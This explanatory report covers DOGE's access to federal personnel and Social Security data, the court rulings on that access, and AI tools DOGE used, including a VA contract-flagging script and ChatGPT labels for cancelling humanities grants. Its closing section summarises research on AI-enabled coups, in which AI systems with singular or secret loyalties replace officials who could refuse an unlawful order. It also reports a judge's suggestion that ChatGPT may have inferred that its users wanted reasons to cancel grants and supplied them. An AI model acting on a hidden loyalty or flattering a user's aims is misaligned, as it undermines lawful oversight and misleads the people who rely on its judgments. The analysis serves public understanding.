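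The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) reports that Cote rejected the unions' separate claim that DOGE itself had acted without any legal authority. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want any copies that DOGE members still hold to be deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). In July the government told the court that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted the plaintiffs' data or shared it improperly. That finding presumably excludes the names and email addresses that career staff had extracted for the mass emails.

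Other judges have seen similar access differently. In August 2025, the Fourth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction on Treasury and ruled on OPM and the Department of Education in the same decision. According to *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*, Judge Jay Richardson wrote for the majority that the harm comes from targeted snooping into people's affairs, which the plaintiffs had not shown. He thought wide access was easier to justify because DOGE's members had a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve technology.

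Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that Judge John Bates, in a Washington, D.C., case about DOGE's access at other agencies, called the government's reasons "incompatible" with the evidence. But he refused to rule for the unions without a trial, because software modernization might still have been the DOGE members' real task. On OPM, Cote's ruling carries more weight than the Fourth Circuit's because she had more evidence and decided whether the access was lawful, while the appeals court considered only whether to block it early in the case. Her ruling does not bind judges elsewhere because it is a trial court decision.

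### Social Security records

SSA's records cover far more people than OPM's. SSA's central identity file, the Numident, contains the details people give when they apply for a Social Security number, such as date and place of birth, citizenship and parents' names. Other SSA systems hold lifetime earnings, medical evidence from disability claims and the bank accounts that receive benefits.

Two unions and a retirees' group sued in Maryland over DOGE's access to these systems. Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary order in March 2025 and a longer-lasting injunction in April. She concluded that the DOGE team was searching for fraud based on little more than suspicion, and had not shown why it needed identifiable records on nearly the whole population. The injunction still allowed trained and vetted members to use anonymized data, and to see particular people's records if they explained the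 need in writing.

On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction while the appeal continued, with three justices dissenting. Its brief, unsigned order let SSA give its DOGE team the records to do its work, but did not explain why that access would comply with the Privacy Act. The order still influenced other cases. Two months later, the Fourth Circuit cited it in its ruling on DOGE's access to data at OPM, Treasury and Education.

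In a whistleblower complaint in August 2025, Charles Borges, SSA's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE members had arranged for a live copy of the Numident, with data on more than 300 million people, to be kept in a cloud environment outside the agency's normal security oversight. According to the complaint, SSA's chief information officer, himself a DOGE member, had approved the copy after deciding that the business need outweighed the security risk. Borges warned that a breach could expose people to identity theft and might force the government to issue new Social Security numbers, though he did not claim to know of a leak. SSA replied that it kept the data in a long-established environment cut off from the internet and knew of no compromise. Borges resigned days later, saying that the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job.

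The two accounts disagreed about who supervised the copy and how safe it was, but SSA's reply did not deny that the copy existed. A copy is a problem even if it never leaks, because the people who control it can search or combine the data without going through the staff who run the original system.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected statements the government had made to Hollander's court. The department said that DOGE members at SSA had exchanged data in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved for this purpose, and that SSA could not tell what they had shared. A member had also sent a password-protected file to people outside the agency, including Steve Davis. SSA believed the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but could not open it to check.

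The same filing revealed that a political advocacy group had asked two DOGE members to analyze state voter rolls. The group wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One of the members signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with the group as an SSA employee, which the agency discovered only months later. SSA had not found evidence that he gave the group any Social Security data. Even so, the episode is the most direct sign that access justified by fraud prevention could serve a political purpose.

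Hollander later ordered discovery, in which the parties must produce documents and testimony, into still-unproven allegations that DOGE had ignored her 2025 orders to stop accessing SSA data. The government asked her to withdraw the discovery order, and she refused, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

In April 2025 The New York Times reported that SSA had gone beyond reading records and changed them, adding more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of people who have died after the administration revoked their permission to stay in the country. Banks, employers and benefit offices use that file, so being listed in it can cut a person off from credit, wages and benefits. The reports suggest that a few record changes could do what would otherwise take separate decisions by many institutions. They also describe the plan as an order from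 SSA's leadership. The Washington Post reported that a senior career technologist who objected was removed from his office, as Treasury's leadership had reportedly done with Lebryk.

### What joining databases makes possible

On 20 March 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14243, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". The order required agency heads to give officials chosen by the president or by the agencies full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate those records. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. Agencies had thirty days to remove internal guidance that hindered such sharing.

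Like DOGE's founding order, it could not override statutes. Tax law restricts who may see a tax return. A 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act requires written agreements for many computer matches between agencies. An agency that finds a discrepancy through such a match must normally verify it and give the person a chance to respond before cutting a benefit. But those rules have exceptions, including for some law enforcement work.

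The fictional case of Ana Torres shows why keeping files separate offers some protection. She moved from Colombia on a work visa in 2009, became a US citizen in 2018 and works for a charity. Her husband has died, and their son receives a survivor's benefit. Four sets of records describe her.

| Record | What it contains about Ana | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tax records | Address, employer, income, dependents | Her immigration history and voting |
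| Social Security records | Birthplace, parents, citizenship status as of 2009, her son's benefit and the bank account that receives it | Her naturalization, unless someone updated the file |
| Immigration records | Visa, naturalization, relatives she sponsored | Her current income and voting |
| State voter roll | Address, date of birth, the elections she voted in and, in some states, her party | Her immigration history and how she voted |

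To combine the files, an analyst must first establish that they all describe the same Ana. Tax and Social Security records both contain her full Social Security number. Immigration files use a different identifying number but often include her Social Security number too. Voter rolls may have only the last four digits of her Social Security number, or a driver's license number, so the analyst may also have to match names and birth dates. Some people share a name and birth date with someone else, and others have changed their name or moved.

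The analyst can then look for contradictions between the files. Ana's Social Security record still lists her as a noncitizen, while the voter roll shows that she has voted, so from those two files alone she appears to have voted illegally. Her immigration file would show that she had become a citizen before she voted. Joining more records can therefore create an error, but it can also correct one if someone checks the right file before acting. If a match wrongly flagged just one voter in a thousand, a state with 8 million registered voters would have 8,000 people like Ana to investigate.

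With the files combined, the analyst can also search by description instead of by name. One query could list everyone who was born abroad, belongs to a particular party and works for a charity that receives federal grants. No single office could produce that list from its own records, and if four offices were asked to help, each could question the list's purpose. A combined database lets a few people make the list without asking those offices.

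The list would also show where Ana is vulnerable, since it contains her address, her employer, her son's benefit and the relatives she sponsored. An official who wanted to pressure her could request a tax audit, a review of the benefit or a new look at her naturalization. An agency with the legal power to act would still have to carry out each request, but its staff might see only an ordinary referral, with no sign that her name came from a politically chosen list.

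In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, working with DOGE, expanded SAVE, a service agencies had long used to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. States can now use it to check many voters at once against Social Security and immigration data. Wired, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that DOGE was combining immigration, Social Security and voting records in a single database. The rulings on the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration concerned access to each agency's own systems and did not establish that such a database existed.

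### The case for sharing records

Musk argued in a Fox News interview that fraud persists because government databases "don't talk to each other" (quoted in Rogelberg 2026, *Judge*). There is good evidence that unconnected records cost money. GAO estimated that agencies made about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. That figure includes mistakes, underpayments and payments without enough documentation, as well as fraud. Another agency's records could reveal some of these payments, such as benefits that continue after the recipient has died.

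The best example comes from pandemic unemployment benefits, which each state paid through its own system. In 2022 the Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments by looking for warning signs such as Social Security numbers used to file claims in several states, or belonging to people who were dead or in federal prison. A state that could see only its own claims could not tell whether someone had already claimed elsewhere. Checking before payment would also have been much cheaper than trying to recover the money.

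Treasury began testing a narrower form of sharing before DOGE existed, under a specific act of Congress that gave it temporary access to SSA's full file of deaths. In January 2025, Treasury said the project had prevented or recovered more than $31 million in improper payments in its first five months. The project compared payments with death records and did not require a team to read anyone's medical evidence or employment file.

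DOGE's best-known claim about Social Security shows how people new to a database can misread it. In February 2025 Musk suggested that millions of implausibly old people might be receiving benefits. SSA's inspector general had already found in 2023 that 18.9 million people aged 100 or over had no date of death in their records, but that almost none of them were receiving payments. The missing dates were a weakness, since criminals can misuse a dead person's Social Security number. But the ages alone could not show who was being paid, and career staff who knew the system could have explained that.

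Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Fortune that pooling so much information would give the government "unprecedented power and control". The successful examples suggest that fighting fraud does not usually require pooling on that scale. To catch a duplicate unemployment claim, a state needs to know whether another state is already paying the same person, and a matching service can answer that with a yes or no. Investigating a suspicious match takes more data, but only about the people it flagged. Hollander's injunction took a similar approach, allowing the DOGE team to search anonymized data and to see identifiable records where a team member could explain the need. The government told the Supreme Court that these limits stopped the team from doing its job, and won the right to work without them.

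## What the AI tools did

DOGE's access gave it far more text than its members could read, and they used AI on some of it. The instructions to the model and some of its output are public for two of these uses, a review of contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the cancellation of humanities grants. For several others, the evidence is little more than press reports, citing unnamed officials, that someone had put government data into an AI system or planned to.

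### Drafting, searching and reviewing spending

*100 Days of DOGE* (Larkin, 2025) collects many of the early press reports, including one on GSAi, a chatbot that the General Services Administration (GSA) gave to 1,500 of its employees. Nover writes in *Elon Musk’s government takeover is powered by AI* that it was meant for everyday office work, such as drafting memos faster. The employee who asked for a draft decided what to do with it. Wired reported that users could choose between models from Anthropic and Meta.

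A GSA spokesperson said developers had been working on this project for 18 months, so it began before DOGE, under the Biden administration. But Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla employee who ran technology at GSA, presented it as a way to keep programs going with fewer people, and suggested it could automate the agency's finance work. Neither Larkin nor Nover mentions a job that it took over.

The Army used a tool called CamoGPT to search its records for references to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility programs, which Trump had ordered agencies to end. The Army confirmed this to Wired by email but did not explain how the model worked. Larkin lists CamoGPT among DOGE's uses of AI, but the search was only loosely connected to DOGE, since the Army ran it itself. An ordinary keyword search could have found most explicit references. A language model could also find documents that discuss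 the subject in different words, but with more false matches.

The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that DOGE members at the Department of Education had put sensitive data, reportedly including personal information about student loans, into AI software to examine the department's programs and spending. The software ran on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which hosts many models, so this does not identify the one they used. The prompts and output are not public either. In a statement quoted by Nover, the department said that the DOGE staff had the necessary clearances and that nothing inappropriate was going on. It did not deny that they had used AI.

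### Employees' emails and messages

The reports about federal workers are more alarming, but the evidence for them is weaker. After OPM's "five things" email, three unnamed sources told NBC that the replies would be fed into a large language model to determine whether each person's work was "mission critical". Musk denied it on X, writing that language models were "not needed here" and that the email was a check on whether employees "had a pulse". No document has emerged to settle the matter, and no dismissal is known to have been based on a model's assessment of a reply. The replies would have been poor evidence of whether a job was essential, since each was five bullet points from someone with an obvious reason to make the job sound essential.

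In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump administration officials had told some employees that DOGE was using AI to monitor communications in at least one agency for hostility to Trump and his agenda. Two days later The Guardian reported that organizations working with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned their staff that an AI tool was monitoring meetings and calls with the agency. The EPA confirmed that it was looking at AI to improve how it worked, but denied using AI in the personnel decisions it made with DOGE. As Larkin reports it, that denial is narrower than the allegation, because an agency could monitor messages without using the results to dismiss anyone. But what officials told the employees may have been false or exaggerated, though such a warning could still make people more careful about what they wrote.

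Reuters also reported in May 2025, citing three unnamed people, that DOGE was using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to analyze government data. The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed its staff to use any particular product. In April, 48 Democratic lawmakers had asked the administration which AI systems DOGE used and whether Grok was among them. They had received no acknowledgment when Larkin wrote on 1 May.

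AutoRIF, one of the programs on Larkin's list, is probably not an AI tool. The Defense Department wrote the software, whose name is short for "Automatic Reduction in Force", more than twenty years ago to help agencies with layoffs. Wired saw screenshots that appeared to show DOGE members editing its code. Software of that age applies fixed rules, and the reports do not say that DOGE added a language model to it.

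### How the Veterans Affairs tool worked

The evidence about VA is much better. Sahil Lavingia, the founder of the online sales company Gumroad, joined DOGE on 17 March 2025 with no experience in health care or government. A presidential order had given agencies thirty days to review their contracts, and VA had 76,000 by its own count, or 90,000 by Lavingia's. He finished the first version of his tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them.

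ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, interviewed Lavingia, and published its findings in June 2025. Lavingia had already put a version of the script on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He says Musk approved this.

The script handled each contract in two passes. It first cut the document to its opening 10,000 characters. That is probably fewer than 2,000 words, since English averages roughly six characters a word including spaces, though ProPublica puts it at about 2,500. The opening pages of a contract contain mostly summary information. OpenAI had models by then that could take in more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA was already paying for.

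In the first pass, the script had the model extract basic facts, such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it gave the model the same opening pages and asked whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Both passes began with the same general instructions. According to Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which reprinted the opening, these called for a short description of who the contract was with, what it provided and who benefited. They also told the model to spare health record systems and other technology that directly supported patient care. Experts told ProPublica that the first pass should not have included material about what to cancel, because the model only had to find facts and the material could confuse it.

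The second pass depended mostly on two tests. The model was supposed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag services that VA's own staff could easily take over. The prompt also included instructions to flag "soft services" and diversity programs and to consider whether prices were reasonable. The prompt did not define diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or specify what made a consultant necessary. It gave no normal prices for comparison, so the model had no sound way to judge whether a contract was expensive.

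Lavingia revised the prompt as he went along. ProPublica found that the only clarifications he made in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought he had probably added one set after a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. These revisions would have tended to make the list of flagged contracts longer.

### Wrong values and wrong judgments

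The first pass listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica traced such errors to the script, which sometimes supplied an outdated version of the contract with a misleadingly large amount, and to the model, which sometimes picked up an unrelated number from the page. This step did not need a language model, because the public database USASpending already listed accurate values. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the amounts.

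The errors of judgment are harder to correct because many follow from the instructions. The model flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patient care and that staff could probably provide it themselves. The first point is true, but a modern hospital can't treat patients without a network. The model also flagged part of VA's purchasing system and many audit and compliance contracts, which it classed as soft services.

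Another contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model had found none of the facts it was asked for, but it still classified the contract as munchable because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. The script showed the model only part of each document and told it to spare contracts linked to patient care, so missing information became a reason to cancel.

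About a third of the contracts the model flagged were labeled as work that could potentially be done in-house. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that making this judgment requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and the available staff. VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and officials aimed to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia conceded that outside companies might do some of this work better. The instruction about DEI produced very few flags, probably because the first pages of a contract rarely mention it.

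### What happened to the flagged contracts

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put them at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees. He said no contract ended "without human review", and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA also said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

VA officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found that the tool had flagged at least two dozen of them. Those included maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, blood sample analysis for a research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. This overlap does not show that the flags caused the cancellations, because if VA had chosen 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been among any given 2,000. The real overlap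 could be much larger than two dozen, since VA had not published a full list of cancellations. On the public evidence, the tool may have had a large effect on which contracts VA ended, or almost none.

It is also unclear how careful the human review was. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, some had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters. Rushed reviews therefore did not start with his tool, but they would have made its mistakes harder to catch. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King later asked VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, citing concerns about the use of AI, ProPublica reported.

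VA called the contract review a "commonsense precedent". In March 2025, a senior official had written to DOGE about using AI and other automation to speed up disability claims, where a mistake would affect an individual veteran's benefits. A small pilot was processing 3 percent of recent claims in under thirty days, and the official wanted to reach 30 percent and then go further.

### Choosing regulations to repeal

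DOGE's plan for federal regulations was more ambitious. Its "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool" would search about 200,000 regulations for ones that statutes no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agencies had until September to complete their lists, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The Washington Post obtained a presentation about the tool dated 1 July 2025 and spoke to four officials familiar with the plans. An extract appears in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*.

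According to the presentation, the tool was tried at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where it completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" in under two weeks, and it wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that AI had recently reviewed rules at the department, according to WJBC. The 1,083 decisions were recommendations, because an agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will stand up in court before it can repeal a section.

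One such tool was SweetREX, named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes how it was supposed to work at HUD, based on internal documents that the advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom of information requests. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each regulation. Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final choice. Sweet said the tool mainly used Google's Gemini models, according to a Wired report excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*.

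The instructions to HUD staff made elimination "the default case". Employees who disagreed with a proposed elimination had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. People still made the decision, but the work fell to those who wanted to keep a rule. An employee with hundreds of rows to check and little time would let a deletion through by leaving the reasons blank.

The legal test was also difficult to apply. The documents pointed the tool to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, which requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the ruling is vague about how Congress can delegate authority to agencies, and doubted that a language model could make reasoned judgments on that basis. An AI tool had earlier produced a HUD spreadsheet that gave each regulation a percentage for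 how far it failed to comply with the law, with no clear explanation of how the tool had calculated it.

A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether HUD rescinded or wrote any rule because of SweetREX. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and its press office did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency had deployed it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

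The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives, films and teaching. In April 2025, almost all of the grants it had awarded under President Biden were cancelled. Scholarly associations and authors sued, and *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs how the grants were cancelled from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

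To carry out Trump's orders, NEH's own staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 by their connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", and marked those with no connection as not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched public grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and labeled some of the results "Craziest Grants".

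Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions, according to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). For each one, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how the model understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

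Many of the answers were strange. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, with an explanation that only summarized the project and ended in "#DEI". It also returned "Yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient Jewish texts, and for one to digitize a medical library's books with movable flaps, with the explanation that the digitization project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It returned "Yes" for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but "No" for one on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas.

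McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody appears to have tested it by running the descriptions through a more neutral prompt. The words "at all" in the prompt could alone explain many of the answers, because almost any humanities project involves some group of people, and a model that took the question literally would often find a connection.

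Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale". With the grants that NEH staff had flagged, the list came to 1,057. Fox sent the results to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald wrote that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the termination notices himself the next day, from an email account outside NEH's normal system and over McDonald's typed signature. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally worked fast to stop government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations".

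ChatGPT's answers did not determine the overall scale of the cuts, because Fox and Cavanaugh also targeted roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had connected to DEI. Their cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants in all, and they spared only about 40, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave little protection. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of those to keep, so a "Yes" could end a grant's chance of being kept, and McDonald's objection did not restore it.

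In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations had violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She rejected the argument that the government was not responsible for ChatGPT's classifications, holding that it had made them its own by adopting them. Fox had also defended some of the classifications under oath, agreeing that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on a single race. The ruling cancelled the termination letters but did not require the government to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

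The government first produced 27 documents for the case, none of which mentioned AI. After McMahon found this record incomplete and allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first ones about ChatGPT. The public might never have learned of ChatGPT's role if the grantees hadn't sued. DOGE may have used AI in similar ways at agencies that faced no such lawsuit.

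### How many hours of work the tools replaced

The VA tool offers the best basis for an estimate if it processed every VA contract, which ProPublica does not establish. Suppose a clerk would need ten minutes to read the opening pages, note the basic facts and apply Lavingia's tests. A proper review would probably take at least two hours, because someone would have to read the whole contract and consult the people who rely on it. The presidential order allowed roughly a month, in which a full-time employee works about 160 hours.

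| Task | Number of items | Assumed time for each | Total hours | People needed for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting VA contracts by their opening pages | 76,000 to 90,000 | 10 minutes | 12,700 to 15,000 | 79 to 94 |
| Reviewing every VA contract properly | 76,000 to 90,000 | 2 hours | 152,000 to 180,000 | 950 to 1,125 |
| Reviewing only the flagged VA contracts properly | 2,000 | 2 hours | 4,000 | 25 |
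| Labeling NEH grant descriptions | 1,162 | 3 minutes | 58 | Less than 1 |

By this estimate, one programmer did in a few weeks what would have taken 80 to 90 clerks a month. If the clerks had needed only five minutes per contract, half as many would have been enough. But the tool replaced only the quick sorting, not the 152,000 or more hours of proper review, and VA's staff still had 4,000 hours of checking to do on the flagged contracts. Skipping those checks would have saved more time, but the model's mistakes would then have affected hospitals.

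At NEH, ChatGPT saved little time, since Fox and Cavanaugh could have read all the grant descriptions themselves in less than a week. It may have been more useful for producing more than a thousand written explanations, which made the spreadsheet look as though someone had considered each grant separately.

DOGE claimed in a presentation that SweetREX could analyze more than 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule in 2.4 hours instead of about 36. This estimate is difficult to believe because the 36-hour baseline gives human readers about 1.3 seconds per comment. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks. At one minute per comment, 100,000 comments would take nearly 1,700 hours. If the tool worked as promised, DOGE had greatly understated how much human reading it would replace.

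### Three kinds of use

The tools were used in three ways, which differed in how much people did before the output took effect. Some drafted text or searched records, and their output had no effect until a person used it. Others ranked items for people to decide on. At NEH, the output amounted to the decision on some grants, because the men who received it adopted it without reading the applications and overruled the official who objected.

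| Use | Model | Who acted on the output | Best evidence | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAi | Anthropic and Meta models, reportedly | The employee who asked | Named official and agency spokesperson | Drafting |
| CamoGPT | CamoGPT | Army staff, presumably | Army's confirmation | Searching |
| Education Department spending | Unknown, on Azure | Unknown | Unnamed sources | Probably searching |
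| VA contracts | Older OpenAI models | VA officials | Code and its named author | Ranking |
| Regulations | Mainly Gemini, for SweetREX | Agency lawyers and staff | Internal documents | Ranking, with deletion as the default |
| NEH grants | ChatGPT | Fox and Cavanaugh | Sworn testimony and spreadsheets | In effect the decision, for some grants |
| "Five things" replies | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed sources, denied by Musk | Ranking, if it happened |
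| Scanning messages for disloyalty | Unknown | Unknown | Secondhand reports, partly denied | Searching, if it happened |
| Grok on government data | Grok | Unknown | Unnamed sources, partly denied | Unclear |

Whether a tool ranks or decides depends more on the people around it than on the model. VA's list would have been a decision if officials had approved everything at the top of it. NEH's spreadsheet would have been only a ranking if Fox and Cavanaugh had accepted McDonald's corrections. SweetREX is a borderline case because HUD's staff had the final say, but a rule would stay on the deletion list unless one of them gave a written reason to keep it.

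## The argument that AI could replace the officials a leader depends on

DOGE's AI tools sorted contracts, labeled grants and drafted text, but people still had to end the contracts, send the letters and run the agencies. Some researchers were already asking what would happen if AI could do that work as well. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders need many people to carry out their decisions.
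2. Those people can refuse, delay, resign or leak, which limits what a leader can do.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. Developers or governments might build that AI to obey the leader above the law.
5. A leader who had such AI would no longer need the people, so a check on power would disappear.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case that AI could replace the officials a leader depends on. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published the report in April 2025. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. It could be a sudden military takeover or an "executive coup", in which a head of state removes the limits on the office one by one. The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks like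 strategy, hacking and public administration. According to the report, the danger depends on systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

The argument above concerns singular loyalty, meaning AI systems built to obey one leader or small group over the law or the institution. An AI system with secret loyalties appears to serve an institution while covertly working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that made it. Exclusive access means that a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan or hack everyone else, which could happen even if the government has hardly adopted AI.

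### How many people a leader needs

Davidson and colleagues start by observing that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that states collect taxes and keep order mainly because people comply voluntarily, so a government depends on far more people than it employs.

But the number who must actively help a leader seize power can be tiny. Davidson and colleagues list successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on a book by Naunihal Singh to explain how this is possible. Most of the army only has to stay out of the way. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side, so plotters seize a radio station, announce that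 the army is behind them and count on nobody contradicting them.

The first premise is therefore weaker for taking power than for governing afterwards, when somebody has to collect taxes and pay pensions. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic one because so many parts of society had stopped cooperating.

This also affects how much AI a plotter would need. Davidson suggested that it could be enough for a tenth of a military's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Replacing most of the people would matter more for staying in power than for seizing it.

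### What refusals have achieved

The report's best-known example of officials refusing an order is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973. President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August.

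In December 2024 South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where lawmakers voted within hours to end it. Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that various commanders refused orders and says this probably prevented something worse. Other soldiers did enter the parliament building.

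Davidson and colleagues also mention soldiers who refused to join coups and employees who exposed wrongdoing at their companies. In the interview, Davidson said that US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, and that this makes it very hard for a president to enlist them in an illegal seizure of power.

Conscience is only part of the reason people refuse. The law review article *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which cites a press report about DOGE in a footnote, stresses the fear of personal punishment. A US official who willfully violates someone's constitutional rights can go to prison. Civil lawsuits are a weaker deterrent because legal immunities protect many officials and governments often pay the damages for them.

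These cases don't show how often officials refuse unlawful orders, and people tend to remember the refusals that mattered. Nixon needed only three attempts to find someone who would dismiss Cox. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to murder and genocide, and the governments that organized those crimes had human staff. Officials can also refuse or delay lawful policies that voters chose, which limits a leader's power without necessarily preventing its abuse.

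The second premise can survive these objections because officials can restrain a leader without stopping every illegal order. A leader who cannot tell in advance which general will refuse, or which clerk will call a journalist, takes a risk with each one. Nixon got the Watergate special prosecutor fired, but the public could see that something was wrong when the attorney general and his deputy left office over the order. If AI systems that reliably obeyed replaced such officials, the leader would no longer face that uncertainty and the public would no longer get that warning.

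### What AI would have to be able to do

Davidson and colleagues support the third premise with an estimate of how much AI labor could exist by 2030. They expect the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10²³ basic operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI made equally good use of each operation, dividing the first number by the others gives the number of human-level copies the company could run:

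- With the highest brain estimate, 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or one million copies.
- With the lowest, 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion copies.

Each copy of an AI system could work all 8,760 hours a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800. Even a million copies would match nearly five million full-time workers in hours worked, roughly double the federal civilian workforce.

The calculation measures the quantity of AI labor more than its ability. It assumes that AI can already do the work as efficiently as a brain, and that the company uses all its computers for this purpose. Many government jobs are also physical. The report cites an estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to below $1, but robots would still need the skill to replace a soldier or a prison guard. Some work also requires legal authority. AI could check a payment voucher,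 but under current law a human certifying officer still has to certify it.

Experts have disagreed widely about the timing. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do every human task by 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The survey predates most of the recent progress in AI, and the gap between the two dates shows how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

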